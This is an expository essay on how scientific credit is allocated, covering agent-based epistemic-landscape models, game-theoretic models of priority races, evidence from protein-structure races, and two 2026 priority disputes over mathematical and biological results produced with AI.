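Many simulations of a scientific field place agents on an epistemic landscape. Each point is one approach to a topic, defined by a question, a set of instruments, a method of analysis and a background theory. Similar approaches lie close together, and the height of a point represents the significance of what a scientist would learn by taking that approach. A movement rule determines where each agent goes next. Her reward is the height she reaches, unless the modeller adds credit separately.

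### Followers and mavericks

Weisberg and Muldoon (2009) introduced this kind of model in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*. Their map has 10,201 squares, with two smooth hills rising from a plain where nothing is significant. Agents start on the plain and learn a square's exact significance just by stepping onto it.

The simulation compared three rules for how scientists move. Controls ignore their colleagues, wander, and climb when they find a slope. Followers check the eight squares around them and move to the best one that somebody has visited, if it is better than their own. Mavericks prefer squares that nobody has visited.

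The mavericks easily performed best, and even a few of them seemed to help everyone else. Adding ten mavericks to 400 followers raised the share of significant approaches that the community explored from 17 to 28 per cent. Weisberg and Muldoon argued that the mavericks helped followers who were stuck to start moving again. Since being a maverick probably takes more resources, they concluded that the best community has many followers and a few mavericks.

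Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson then read the program and reported in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2015) that two of the three rules didn't work as described. Controls on the plain stood still 98 per cent of the time. Followers could move to a visited square that was only as good as their own, so a follower alone on the plain would move back and forth between two squares for ever.

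The table gives the results for ten agents of each type, before and after the correction.

| Rule | Runs that found both hilltops, original | Average steps, original | Runs that found both hilltops, corrected | Average steps, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 95% | 6,075 | 100% | 107 |
| Followers | 0% | – | 79% | 123 |
| Mavericks | 99% | 80 | 75% | 121 |

The mavericks lost their lead, falling from 99 to 75 per cent. Alexander and colleagues reported no error in the maverick rule, so the fall must come from some other difference between the two programs. They also counted each group's discoveries separately, and found that a hundred followers explored 23 per cent of the significant approaches on their own and 21 per cent when 50 mavericks joined them. The mavericks hadn't helped the followers, but had made the extra discoveries themselves.

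The philosopher Johanna Thoma raised an objection unrelated to the code in *The Epistemic Division of Labor Revisited* (2014). She noted that even in the original results, a community made up entirely of mavericks beat every mixture. She thought the followers were unrealistic because they spend much of their time repeating other people's work, which earns nothing in the model. The economist John Hicks, for example, followed Keynes's lead after reading the *General Theory* but did not repeat Keynes's work. Real scientists can also read about work that is more than one small step from their own and move there.

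In Thoma's own model, followers avoid duplicating work, and a mixture of explorers and followers does better under many circumstances, but only if scientists are flexible enough to change topic and know enough about work unlike their own. The more flexible and better informed they are, the more the mixture helps.

The benefit also depends on the problem. Pöyhönen (2016), in *Value of cognitive diversity in science*, extended the landscape model and found that diversity and learning from colleagues help only when the problems are difficult enough. Alexander and colleagues used a different kind of landscape, borrowed from biology, in which each agent accepts or rejects each proposition on a list, and the value of each choice depends on some of her other choices. When they assigned these values at random, letting agents copy one another's improvements barely changed how well they did. A change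 that helps one scientist may hurt a colleague with different beliefs. On a smoother landscape of this kind, copying roughly halved the time agents needed, from 994 steps to 508 in one setting.

Whether scientists should learn from one another depends on the shape of the epistemic landscape, and nobody knows the shape of a real one. The right rules for the simulated scientists are just as hard to determine. *Epistemic Landscapes Reloaded* (2018) reproduced Weisberg and Muldoon's results in another programming language but also reported that small changes to the agents' rules can have important effects.

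These simulations can show that a mechanism is possible, such as explorers and followers doing better together than apart, but not how large the effect is in a real field. Weisberg and Muldoon themselves warned that quantitative conclusions would be premature.

These simulations also can't show whether credit measures significance, because their agents see significance directly. Weisberg and Muldoon suggest that high significance in the model probably corresponds to prestigious publications or grants in real science, but this only restates Merton's claim that credit reflects significance.

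### Who enters a race for credit

Other models include credit explicitly. *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (Bergstrom, Foster and Song, 2016) models which scientists will drop their everyday work to race for the solution to a famous problem. Each scientist has some scientific capital, which covers her ability, money, equipment and contacts. Her chance of being first is her share of all the capital in the race. The winner gets the whole prize, and everyone who enters pays a fixed cost and gives up other work until the race ends.

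A scientist's expected payoff is (V − xd)h/H − F, where V is the prize, d is the problem's difficulty, x is the value of the work she gives up (per unit of capital and time), h is her capital, H is the total capital in the race, and F is the cost of entry. In one of the paper's examples, this comes to 15h/H − 4. Alice has 10 units of capital, Bob has 5 and Carol has 4. If only Alice and Bob enter, their expected payoffs are 6 and 1. Carol would lose 0.84 on average by joining them, so she stays out.

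Alice and Carol could also race without Bob, since he would then expect a small loss from joining. Bergstrom and colleagues think this outcome is less likely, because Carol would lose more than Bob from a mistaken entry. In general, they find that the scientists with the most capital enter and the rest stay out.

Too many or too few scientists may work on a problem, because each considers her own chance of winning rather than how much sooner society will have the answer. The result assumes that everyone knows everyone else's capital and how hard the problem is. Bergstrom and colleagues accept that a problem can bring prestige but have little value to society.

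### How unfair credit can help

In 2011 the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Sigal Oren modelled researchers choosing among several projects. According to Bergstrom and colleagues, Kleinberg and Oren found that seemingly unfair allocation of credit, including the Matthew effect, can spread researchers efficiently across projects.

In an invented example, two equally able researchers can each work on problem X, worth 10 to the community, or problem Y, worth 6. Each has an even chance of solving whichever she picks, and the credit for solving a problem equals its value. If they take one problem each, the community can expect 5 + 3 = 8. If both take X, it can expect only 7.5, because they may both solve it and the second solution adds nothing.

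With fair sharing, both researchers choose X, because each can expect 3.75 there and only 3 by moving alone to Y. If the more famous researcher gets all the credit when both solve X, the other can expect only 2.5 from X, so she moves to Y and the community gets its 8. Giving Y more credit than it is worth would also draw one of them there. If solving Y earned 8 units of credit, moving there would be worth 4.

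The Matthew effect works here because it gives the less famous researcher credit for exactly what she adds to X, so she has no reason to crowd in. This requires that the two researchers be equally able and that both know the odds. Giving Y the right amount of extra credit also requires someone to know what both problems are worth, and people usually consult credit because nobody knows that. Kleinberg and Oren also found that in many cases the credit system has too few adjustable parts to produce the best distribution of researchers.

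As in Kitcher's example, researchers who only wanted the problems solved, no matter who solved them, would split up without any such incentive. But O'Connor (2019), in *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science*, cites an argument by Erich Kummerfeld and Kevin Zollman that every truth-seeking scientist would want to leave risky experiments to others. Wanting credit gives a scientist a reason to run one herself. Zollman compared the two motives in a 2018 economic model and concluded that science often does best when scientists want both truth and credit.

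### Sharing results and rushing them

In 2015, the philosopher Remco Heesen argued that scientists competing under the priority rule can lose their incentive to keep data secret until the end of a race if partial results also earn credit. In his model, a race has several stages, and a scientist who publishes one stage secures the credit for it but lets rivals catch up. Under certain symmetry assumptions, the only equilibrium is for everyone to share everything. In Bergstrom and colleagues' version, a scientist is most likely to withhold a result when she is strong, her rivals are weak, and the stage she has just solved earns little credit or was hard.

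Sharing intermediate results can slow research in a model by Bergstrom and colleagues, because scientists are free to leave the race. If everyone had to stay, sharing would speed it up. In their example, Daniela has 10 units of capital and Elton has 6, and both want to know how a bacterium spread from songbirds to ducks and geese. The work has two stages, sequencing genomes and then working out the biochemistry. If they publish the first stage, Elton expects a loss on the second and drops out, whereas he stays to the end if they can publish only the complete answer. With the paper's figures, the answer takes an average of 2.44 units of time with sharing and 2.31 without.

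Bergstrom and colleagues also report that society is better off without sharing in this case, with a payoff of 55.28 compared with 51.03 with sharing. I don't think their own formula supports this. It gives about 52.5 without sharing and 54.8 with it, because secrecy keeps Elton away from other useful work for longer, and society loses more from that than it gains from getting the answer slightly earlier. Secrecy would be better for society if the answer were worth, say, ten times as much to it. So the example shows that sharing can slow a discovery down, but not that society loses by it. An experiment they cite from computational biology provides some evidence for the mechanism, since more people took part when nobody disclosed partial results.

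Heesen's later work is less favourable to credit. In 2018 he used a rational-choice model to argue that the reward system pushes scientists to put speed and impact ahead of reproducibility, which is whether other scientists get the same result when they repeat the work.

In an invented example, a scientist can publish either 12 papers a year, of which 60 per cent hold up, or 6, of which 90 per cent do. If every paper earns the same credit on publication, rushing earns twice as much. If a false result does as much harm as a true one does good, the careful scientist's net contribution to science is equivalent to 4.8 true papers a year, and the hasty one's is only 2.4. This conflict between earning credit and benefiting science would go away if readers could recognise a false result immediately, or if its author later lost enough credit.

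### Which laboratories leave descendants

In the models discussed so far that include credit explicitly, credit affects science by changing what scientists choose to do. O'Connor showed that credit could change science even if nobody responded to it, because laboratories with more credit place more students, who then run laboratories like the ones that trained them.

Her simulation starts with 100 laboratories, each equally likely to be conservative or risk-taking. In each round, they do research and collect credit. The program then removes the oldest laboratory in one random sample and copies the laboratory with the most credit in another. Conservative laboratories succeed 80 per cent of the time and earn 1 unit of credit per success. Risk-taking laboratories succeed less often, at rates that vary by laboratory, but earn more credit per success.

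In O'Connor's simulation, risk-taking can spread even though most risk-takers do badly, because the program copies the best laboratory in a sample. In one setting, risky success rates range from zero to 38 per cent. If a risky success earns 7 units of credit, the average risk-taking laboratory earns about 0.81 a round, almost the same as a conservative one, but the best can earn 2.66. Fierce competition for jobs makes risk-taking more likely to spread.

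This changes if students can't repeat their supervisor's success. A student who draws a new success rate at random will typically make only 0.56 a round, however successful her supervisor was. Students from conservative laboratories do as well as their teachers did, so conservative science eventually takes over.

The result therefore depends on whether people can teach others to succeed at risky science. The laureates Zuckerman interviewed thought they had learned their taste for important problems from their teachers, which is some reason to think this can be taught. O'Connor offers the model only as a possible explanation of how conservatism arises, and notes that it applies best where credit and scientific progress go together.

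### How authorship rules might evolve

The rules for giving credit can evolve too. Some fields put the author who contributed most first, some list authors alphabetically, and some put the senior scientist last regardless of contribution. *The Evolution of Scientific Credit* (Handfield and Zollman, 2025) models a junior and a senior researcher who must agree on a rule before they work together. Each prefers either ordering by contribution or always putting the junior author first. They fail to collaborate only if the junior insists on going first and the senior insists on ordering by contribution.

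Readers in the model judge the quality of the joint paper perfectly but have to guess who did what. Sometimes they give all the credit to the first author or to the senior one. Either rule can become established. The junior-first rule is more likely to do so when senior researchers have more to lose from a failed collaboration, because they then adapt faster, and giving up first place is the safe way to adapt. This might explain why senior scientists are listed last in laboratory sciences, where one person often runs many collaborations at once. But junior researchers have less secure jobs, which could put more pressure on them, and Handfield and Zollman say the balance between these pressures is an open empirical question.

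In their second model, researchers already have a rule and decide whether to collaborate under it. Ordering by contribution consistently produced more successful collaborations than the other rules did. Under those rules, some researchers refused to take part because they would do most of the work without recognition or would get less credit than a partner who had done about the same amount.

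## Races to solve protein structures: what being second costs

Theories of the priority rule mostly assume that the winner of a scientific race takes all or nearly all the credit. This is hard to check. Losers often drop their projects, which leaves no published record of the race. If they do publish, someone has to decide whether the two papers report the same result and whether the second team learned anything from the first.

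The economists Hill and Stein studied structural biology, where these problems are manageable. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules, usually by X-ray crystallography, the method Franklin used on DNA. They store their results in a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank, which opened in 1971 with seven structures and now has more than 150,000.

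### How the data bank records a race

Journals require authors to deposit a structure in the Protein Data Bank before they publish it. The bank records the date but keeps the structure secret, even from the journal's referees, until the paper appears, usually two to six months later. If no paper appears within a year, the bank releases the structure. It also groups proteins by the similarity of their amino acid sequences (the chains of units that make them up), so nobody has to judge from the wording of two papers whether they are about the same thing.

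Hill and Stein counted a race whenever two teams had both deposited structures of the same or a very similar protein before either structure became public, so the losing team must have finished without seeing the winner's. They left out near ties, where the releases were less than two weeks apart. They found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5 per cent of all projects.

In one of these races, teams at Leiden University and the University of California, Irvine, both worked on an enzyme bound to its partner protein. Leiden collected its X-ray data seven months before Irvine, but Irvine deposited its structure on 27 March 2013, a week before Leiden. Irvine published in *Science* and received 52 citations over five years. Leiden published two months later in the *Journal of Molecular Biology* and received 39. The Leiden team learned of Irvine's structure while its own paper was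 under review, and reported that the two structures agreed almost exactly on how the proteins fit together.

### What the loser gets

Comparing winners with losers shows the effect of losing only if luck largely decides who wins. Winning teams came from top-50 universities slightly more often (28 per cent against 22), but Hill and Stein's results barely changed when they adjusted for this and other differences. The winners' structures were hardly any better than the losers'.

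Losing a race lowered a project's chance of publication by 2.6 percentage points, from 88 per cent. It lowered the chance of appearing in one of the field's ten leading journals by 6 percentage points, from 32 per cent. Over five years, the losing project received 21 per cent fewer citations than the winning one, or 44 per cent of the pair's total.

The losing team misses out on most of these citations because of the journal its paper appears in. When both teams published in ranked journals, the loser received 16 per cent fewer citations. After Hill and Stein adjusted for the journal each paper appeared in, the gap fell to 4 per cent. Losing papers sometimes appear in *Science*, *Nature* or *Cell*, but 90 per cent of those were already under review when the rival structure came out. Editors at these journals apparently reject most papers submitted after that.

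Structural biologists expected losing a race to do much more harm than it did. Hill and Stein asked them to imagine that a rival had beaten them to publication in *Science* on a very promising project. The table compares their average answers with the results for all races and for a subset closer to the imagined race, in which a team published in a top journal and the loser learned of its defeat early.

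| | Scientists' expectation | All races | Similar races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing a race before publication | 27% | 3% | 8% |
| Chance of publishing after losing | 67% | 85% | 98% |
| Citations lost, compared with the winner | 59% | 21% | 14% |
| Loser's share of the pair's citations | 29% | 44% | 46% |

Only 9 per cent of the scientists contacted replied, and worried scientists may have been more likely to reply. Respondents may also have counted a rival paper on a related question as a defeat, which the data bank would not record as one. Even so, the gap in expected citations is large.

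So the winner doesn't take all the citations in structural biology, but there are two reasons not to treat 44 per cent as the full effect of losing. First, every losing team in the main sample had already finished its structure. Hill and Stein also studied teams that had collected their X-ray data but not yet deposited a structure when a rival's came out. Those that carried on took 1.4 years longer than teams that lost after depositing, and tended to add more structures and more analysis of what the protein does. Their citation gap was 28 per cent. Second, teams that gave up before depositing anything don't appear in the data.

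The other reason is that losing seems to affect a scientist's other work. Over the next five years, members of losing teams received 20 per cent fewer citations to their other papers, and the gap was 34 per cent for people who had been publishing for seven years or less. Those newer scientists were also 12 per cent less likely to publish again in the biomedical literature. The estimates are smaller and less certain after ten years. Still, a modest difference in credit for one result can apparently grow into a larger one over a career, as we would expect from Merton's account of the Matthew effect.

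### Being first and being famous

Hill and Stein also compared teams with different reputations, which they estimated from the authors' publication records and institutions. In races between evenly matched teams, the winner received about 55 per cent of the citations. When a high-reputation team beat a low-reputation one, it received 65 per cent. When the low-reputation team won, it received only 46 per cent, less than the team it had beaten.

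In these mismatched races, the famous team got 65 per cent when it won and 54 per cent when it lost, a difference of 11 percentage points. Reputation mattered more than being first, since a famous winner got 19 points more than an obscure one.

This is much better evidence for the Matthew effect than the two papers by Lewontin and Hubby, because the teams described the same or very similar proteins and their structures scored about equally well on technical quality. Famous teams might still write clearer papers or include more useful experiments. Unless that explains the whole difference, citation counts fail the prestige test here.

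### Do important structures get worse work?

The fear of losing a race can do harm even if the loser isn't much worse off. Heesen suggested, based on a model, that competition for credit favours speed over reproducibility. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) tested a similar idea on the same data bank.

In their model, a scientist chooses how much time, m, to spend on a structure before publishing. Her expected reward is e^(−rm) × P × Q(m) × [πa + (1 − π)b], where r is how heavily she discounts later rewards, P is the project's potential, and Q(m) is the quality she reaches in that time. Her chance of finishing first is π, and a and b are the shares of credit for first and second place. More time improves the structure but lowers π if she has a rival.

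P multiplies the whole reward, so it has no direct effect on how long she should work. The size of the prize cancelled out of Kitcher's calculation in the same way. But a more important structure attracts more rivals, which gives her a reason to hurry. The model therefore predicts that scientists will do their worst work on the most important structures.

Scientists' beliefs about credit can affect when they publish. Suppose a scientist can publish now at a quality of 0.7, with a 70 per cent chance of being first, or wait and reach 0.8, with a 40 per cent chance. If she knows that first and second place share the credit 56 to 44, she waits, because publishing now is worth 0.367 and waiting is worth 0.390 (ignoring discounting). If she believes that the split is 71 to 29, as the surveyed scientists did on average, she values publishing now at 0.409 and waiting at only 0.366, so she rushes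 because she overestimates how much credit she would lose by coming second.

To measure potential, Hill and Stein used facts that scientists knew before they solved each structure, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from, its gene and the number of earlier papers about it, to predict how many citations the structure's paper would receive. The predictions explained only about 18 per cent of the variation in citation rank, but this still means that part of a paper's citation count depends on the choice of protein, not on how well anyone did the work.

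They measured the quality of that work separately, using three scores that the bank calculates or checks itself. Resolution measures how detailed the X-ray data is. R-free measures how well the proposed structure fits data that the scientist set aside while building it. The third score counts parts of the protein chain bent at implausible angles, which usually indicate mistakes.

Hill and Stein compared structures at the 90th percentile of potential with structures at the 10th. The high-potential structures were about 60 per cent more likely to be in a race. Scientists took about two and a half months less to get from X-ray data to a deposited structure for them, and their combined quality score was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

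Adjusting for the size of the molecule, which strongly predicts quality, reduced the quality gap by only about a tenth. This suggests that any extra difficulty in solving important proteins explains little of the gap. The gap was smaller but still present among structures from the same laboratory head, so careless scientists choosing fashionable proteins can't be the whole explanation.

Structural genomics groups provide a better comparison. These are publicly funded consortia whose job is to solve a wide range of proteins and release the structures for others to use. They publish papers on about 19 per cent of their structures, compared with 83 per cent for other laboratories, so they have less reason to care about priority. If important proteins were just harder to solve, the quality of structures should fall as steeply with a protein's potential for these groups as for other laboratories.

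Between the same two levels of potential, structure quality fell by about 0.26 standard deviations for the consortia and 0.65 for other scientists. Hill and Stein attribute the difference, about 0.4, to competition. They consider this a conservative estimate because the consortia may also care a little about priority. But the estimate could be too high if the consortia took on the easier of the important proteins. Their structures were smaller and simpler on average.

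Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment in several fields, randomly varying how competitive an imaginary project seemed. Researchers who thought a project was very competitive said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks. This makes rushing a more convincing explanation, although people may not behave as they say they would.

The loss of quality matters for drug design, which needs detailed structures, though a rough one may be enough to show how a protein works. About 35 per cent of the structures from ordinary laboratories missed a suggested threshold for resolution in drug design, and about 45 per cent missed the one for R-free.

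Later teams recover most of the lost quality, but usually by doing a new experiment. Using an estimated cost of $120,000 per structure, Hill and Stein calculate that these improvements have cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971. Allowing for uncertainty about the cost per structure widens the range to $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion. The upper estimates seem high, because $6.6 billion would pay for 55,000 structures at $120,000 each, more than a third of the bank's 150,000. Racing also benefits other scientists, who get the first structure sooner.

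### Protecting the runner-up

In 2018, *PLoS Biology* announced a scoop protection policy that also covers papers extending a recently published study. The journal's editors compared the losing team to climbers who reach the top of Everest second.

According to Dasgupta and David, one reason to give the second team little credit is that it can't prove it would have succeeded without seeing the first team's answer. In structural biology the second team often can, because the deposit date shows that it finished before the rival structure became public. An editor could therefore protect these teams without rewarding copyists.

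Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan (2021), in *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help*, tested the idea in a simulation. Rewarding priority led the simulated scientists to evolve towards smaller samples, which made their results less reliable. Giving larger rewards for second-place results reduced the harm, as did making each study harder to start. But large rewards for negative results encouraged small samples, and the simulation suggested that faster journal decisions could also lower quality. These results support the reasoning behind scoop protection, but they don't measure the effect of any journal's policy.

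Journals could probably make a difference, since most of the citations a scooped paper loses are due to where it appears. But a policy of accepting scooped papers at *PLoS Biology* won't help much if *Science*, *Nature* and *Cell* still want only the first result. Some journals seem embarrassed to publish the second. When Hill and Stein asked one publisher for its submission and acceptance dates, it agreed only on condition of anonymity, because it didn't want public evidence that it published scooped papers.

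### Two similar results with different credit

These races also provide a test for measures of significance. Each race leaves two nearly identical results that independent teams finished at about the same time, and one usually gets more credit than the other. A measure that tracks significance should rate the two equally, while one that predicts credit should rate the winner higher. This version of the divergence test doesn't depend on a historian rediscovering someone like Waterston.

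The judge would have to assess both results as of the time the teams deposited them. Once the winner's structure is public, the loser's confirms it but adds less that is new, and the judge could reasonably mark it down for that. The papers may also differ more than the structures do. The title of Irvine's paper presented the work as an explanation of how the enzyme recognises its partner, while the title of Leiden's described the structure and the methods used to find it. The fairest test would use proteins with identical sequences and similar quality scores, and show the judge only the structural findings.

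Rating the two equal isn't enough, because a judge who gives every paper the same mark would pass. So the test also needs pairs that really differ, such as a detailed structure and a poor one of the same protein, where the bank's quality scores supply an answer that doesn't depend on citations. (These scores measure how well someone did the work, which is only part of significance.)

A predictor of credit might also pass by accident if its input leaves out the journal and the authors' names, because it may then have no way to distinguish the winning paper from the losing one. Adding those details and then swapping them between the two papers would show whether the predictor relies on them. This matters for AI models trained on citations, because in Hill and Stein's mismatched races the better-known team received more citations on average even when it lost.

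Michaël Bikard, a management researcher, has a method for finding similar pairs in other fields. In a 2020 paper on "idea twins", he looked for papers with similar content that came out at about the same time and that later authors often cited together. Hill and Stein point out that the method misses cases in which one paper received nearly all the citations or the losing team never published. Twins can supply matched results from fields without a data bank, but they would make credit look more evenly divided than it is.

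## Two priority disputes over results produced with AI, September 2026

Mathematicians have no equivalent of the Protein Data Bank, whose deposit dates usually let structural biologists who lose a race show that they finished before the winner's answer became public. In September 2026, two teams using AI published closely related results about fluid flow within about twelve hours of each other, and they disagree about whether one team's unpublished work helped the other. A dispute over an enzyme system began later that month. In both disputes, the complainants had put drafts into an AI tool made by the company they were complaining about.

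### What the mathematicians were trying to prove

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases move. Nobody knew whether a three-dimensional fluid that starts out moving smoothly always continues to do so, or whether its speed in the equations can become infinite within a finite time, which is called a blowup. The Clay Mathematics Institute, a US foundation, made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for an answer. The official statement gives four versions to prove. Smooth flows last forever in A and B, but can break down in C and D, which also allow a smooth outside force to push the fluid. Mathematicians often work in parallel on the Euler equations, which describe a fluid with no viscosity.

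Most specialists searched for blowups with computer simulations, but Luis Martínez-Zoroa and his doctoral adviser, Diego Córdoba, used pen-and-paper methods. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, they combine an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved solution, into a solution that blows up. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations. But the combined force was rough, and the prize requires a smooth one.

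Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic who was working in a personal capacity, spent about a year trying to make the force smooth. They used several AI models, including Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's coding tool Codex.

### From a rumour to a proof in four days

OpenAI gave its side in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). Buckmaster gave his in a public statement, which Quanta Magazine and Live Science (*'Why would you ruin your career?'*) describe. Lean, which appears in the table, is a programming language for writing proofs so that a computer can check every step.

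| 2026 | Buckmaster and Alpöge | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 15 August | Prove blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force | |
| 22 August | Finish checking the proof in Lean | |
| 28 August | | Starts training a new internal model |
| 1 September | | Hears a rumour and launches its agents |
| 3 September | Hear that OpenAI knows of their progress | |
| 5 September | | Obtains a Navier–Stokes proof |
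| 6 September | Buckmaster talks to OpenAI | Finishes its Lean check and contacts the pair |
| 7 September | Publish just before midnight | |
| 8 September | | Announces its proof in the morning |

The rumour was that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. OpenAI decided to try its new model on all the open ones, plus a few other high-impact questions. It ran many copies of the model as agents, which could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message others in their group. For Navier–Stokes, it gave versions A and B of the problem to some groups and C and D to others.

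Nearly 100 agents worked on the Euler equations and, after about 50 hours, found a blowup with no outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. It also used Codex to collect the groups' most useful ideas and share them among the groups. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents and proved version C about 88 hours after the first agents started. Another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to write the proof in Lean and check it.

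The agents produced about 300 billion tokens, the units of text that a model generates. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, Willison (2026) calculated that they would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. About 130 billion of the tokens were for Navier–Stokes, which would cost $6.5 million at the same price. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research, put the actual computing cost at several million dollars.

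Buckmaster and Alpöge had a computer-checked proof for 16 days before they published it. They used the time to make it readable, because Buckmaster considered the first machine-written version the most horrendous proof he had ever read. OpenAI's search and Lean check took 105 hours, less than a third of that time. When the pair learned that OpenAI had heard about their work, they published early, and Buckmaster apologised that one of their three papers was "AI slop".

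### What the two sides dispute

Both sides agree that OpenAI's effort began after the rumour. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said so, writing that "we were curious if ours could do it too". OpenAI recognises the pair's priority on the Euler equations with a smooth force and claims only the Navier–Stokes result, which the pair had not solved.

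The origin of the rumour is less clear. Altman attributed it to the internet. The blog post *A Modest Proposal* reports finding no internet rumour from 1 September, and cites a 5 September description that traces the story to private, third-hand messages starting at OpenAI. The origin matters because a rumour that "somebody has solved a Millennium problem" is much less useful to a rival than one that "somebody is getting somewhere with a smooth force".

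The talks on 6 September are the most bitterly contested part of the dispute. Engadget's *What's going on with OpenAI and the Navier-Stokes controversy?* summarises two proposals that Buckmaster says OpenAI made. The pair could publish their Euler result and OpenAI would publish Navier–Stokes the next day, or Buckmaster could write up the Navier–Stokes result alone and credit OpenAI's model. He says that Bubeck twice asked for Alpöge's name to be removed because Alpöge worked for Anthropic. He also says that when he threatened to go public, the reply was "Why would you ruin your career?"

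Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory" and denied asking for the removal of Alpöge's name. In its announcement, OpenAI described the approach as an offer of a joint release that would recognise the pair's priority. But Altman also wrote that OpenAI had offered Buckmaster the lead authorship of a rewritten proof and had found it difficult to offer the same to an Anthropic employee. So both sides seem to accept that OpenAI treated the two men differently because Alpöge worked for Anthropic. They disagree about whether Bubeck demanded the removal of Alpöge's name, and outsiders can't settle this because there is no public recording.

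Either way, the offer was odd by the standards of Merton's reward system, in which authorship records who did the work, because Buckmaster had not produced OpenAI's proof. OpenAI could give the authorship away because it mainly wanted to show what its model could do, and it said it would not claim the prize.

### Where did the idea come from?

Buckmaster and Alpöge had been putting their drafts into Codex throughout the project. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI's model had access to those sessions or had trained on them. According to Buckmaster, OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, but the company didn't answer the question about training. He says he doesn't know whether OpenAI used the drafts and that he isn't accusing anyone.

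OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before publication. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* quotes Bubeck as saying at a press briefing, "We did not use their prompt or proofs to prompt our models." A model could still absorb an idea from its training data without anyone at the company having read it. OpenAI first said that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out.

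OpenAI later took a firmer position. According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, the company said an internal investigation had ruled out any influence of Buckmaster's Codex prompts on the system, including through training. This may well be right, but OpenAI investigated itself using records that only it holds. Buckmaster has called for an independent investigation.

The dates are consistent with the drafts having been in OpenAI's training data, but don't show that they were. OpenAI began training the new model on 28 August, six days after the pair finished their Lean check, and switched its agents to a further trained version during the search. OpenAI says it doesn't train on enterprise customers' material by default and lets personal users opt out. Live Science could not establish which kind of account Buckmaster had.

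Buckmaster is suspicious mainly because of the method. He knew of almost nobody else trying to get a blowup from a smooth force, so he called the word "forced" a bright red flag. But versions C and D of the official problem mention a force, and OpenAI gave its agents all four versions. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had also published their approach, and the agents could read a stored copy of the internet. Quanta Magazine reports that both teams relied heavily on that earlier work. Two teams that start from the same papers will probably produce similar proofs, even if neither has seen the other's drafts.

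OpenAI replies that its proofs differ significantly from the pair's. This is a good argument for the Euler equations, where its agents found a blowup without a force and by different means, but a weaker one for Navier–Stokes, where its proof followed a method similar to the pair's, according to Scientific American. An unusual lemma or mistake found only in the pair's drafts and OpenAI's proof would be much better evidence of copying than a shared general method. An even better test would be to train the same model without the drafts and see whether it still finds the proof, but only OpenAI could do that.

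Older disputes had similar problems. Leibniz's accusers pointed to papers by Newton that Leibniz might have seen, and historians could later compare the manuscripts. A language model leaves no such record of where an idea came from. The nearest equivalent is its training data, which in this case belongs to one of the parties.

### How well do outsiders know that the proof is right?

Lean can verify a proof before anyone understands it, but it checks only the exact statement someone typed in. People still have to confirm that this statement matches the intended problem and that the written paper contains the same argument as the code.

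Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study, published on 6 October by a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, which found that OpenAI's Lean code does not correspond to its written proof. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. The mismatch probably doesn't threaten the theorem, but it does make it harder to say which argument OpenAI should get credit for, or to compare that argument with anyone's drafts.

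The Clay Institute said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its review would be "deliberately unhurried". Its rules require a solution to have been in print for at least two years and to be generally accepted by mathematicians. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called the announcement a milestone but said only that a major problem "may finally have been resolved". It also raised questions about authorship, credit and access to research tools, and noted that OpenAI had signed a paper acknowledging that mathematicians and AI models produced the result together.

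On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper claiming a blowup in the Navier–Stokes equations with no outside force. That would be a stronger result than OpenAI's, since the fluid's own motion alone would cause the breakdown. Globes' *אחרי סערת OpenAI* reports that they again published before they had finished editing because they feared others would overtake them. They left out a file of numerical data needed to check a key step. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* found that nobody outside the team had yet reported verifying the proof.

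The same day, Alpöge released a proof, made with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean code, and outside experts certified it a day later. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared his own work towards a proof, written without AI, with other mathematicians months earlier. His draft ran to 900 pages and was unfinished when Alpöge published. The Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced it within hours. If Masullo's proof holds up, he may have had the essential argument first, but under the priority rule Alpöge's publication still comes first.

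### The enzyme system

The second dispute concerns ART, an enzyme system. Anthropic announced on 23 September that Claude had helped discover it, Reuters reported. A research group in Copenhagen objected that it had been studying the system since 2022 and had shared its findings with Claude, according to *The New York Times*. Anthropic has denied the accusation.

In this dispute, Anthropic is in the position OpenAI was in two weeks earlier, so the problem isn't limited to one company. The Copenhagen group's claim has two parts that need different evidence. Dated drafts or a patent filing could show that somebody knew about the system before Claude worked on it, which would be enough to undermine a claim of novelty. Showing that Claude got the idea from those drafts would require examining what the model was trained on and what it could read while it was working, and Anthropic controls those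 records.

An enzyme system is also harder to verify than a theorem. No program can confirm from a description that the enzymes work as the discoverers claim or are useful. Biologists have to test them in the laboratory, so whoever announced the discovery may get credit long before anyone knows how much it matters.

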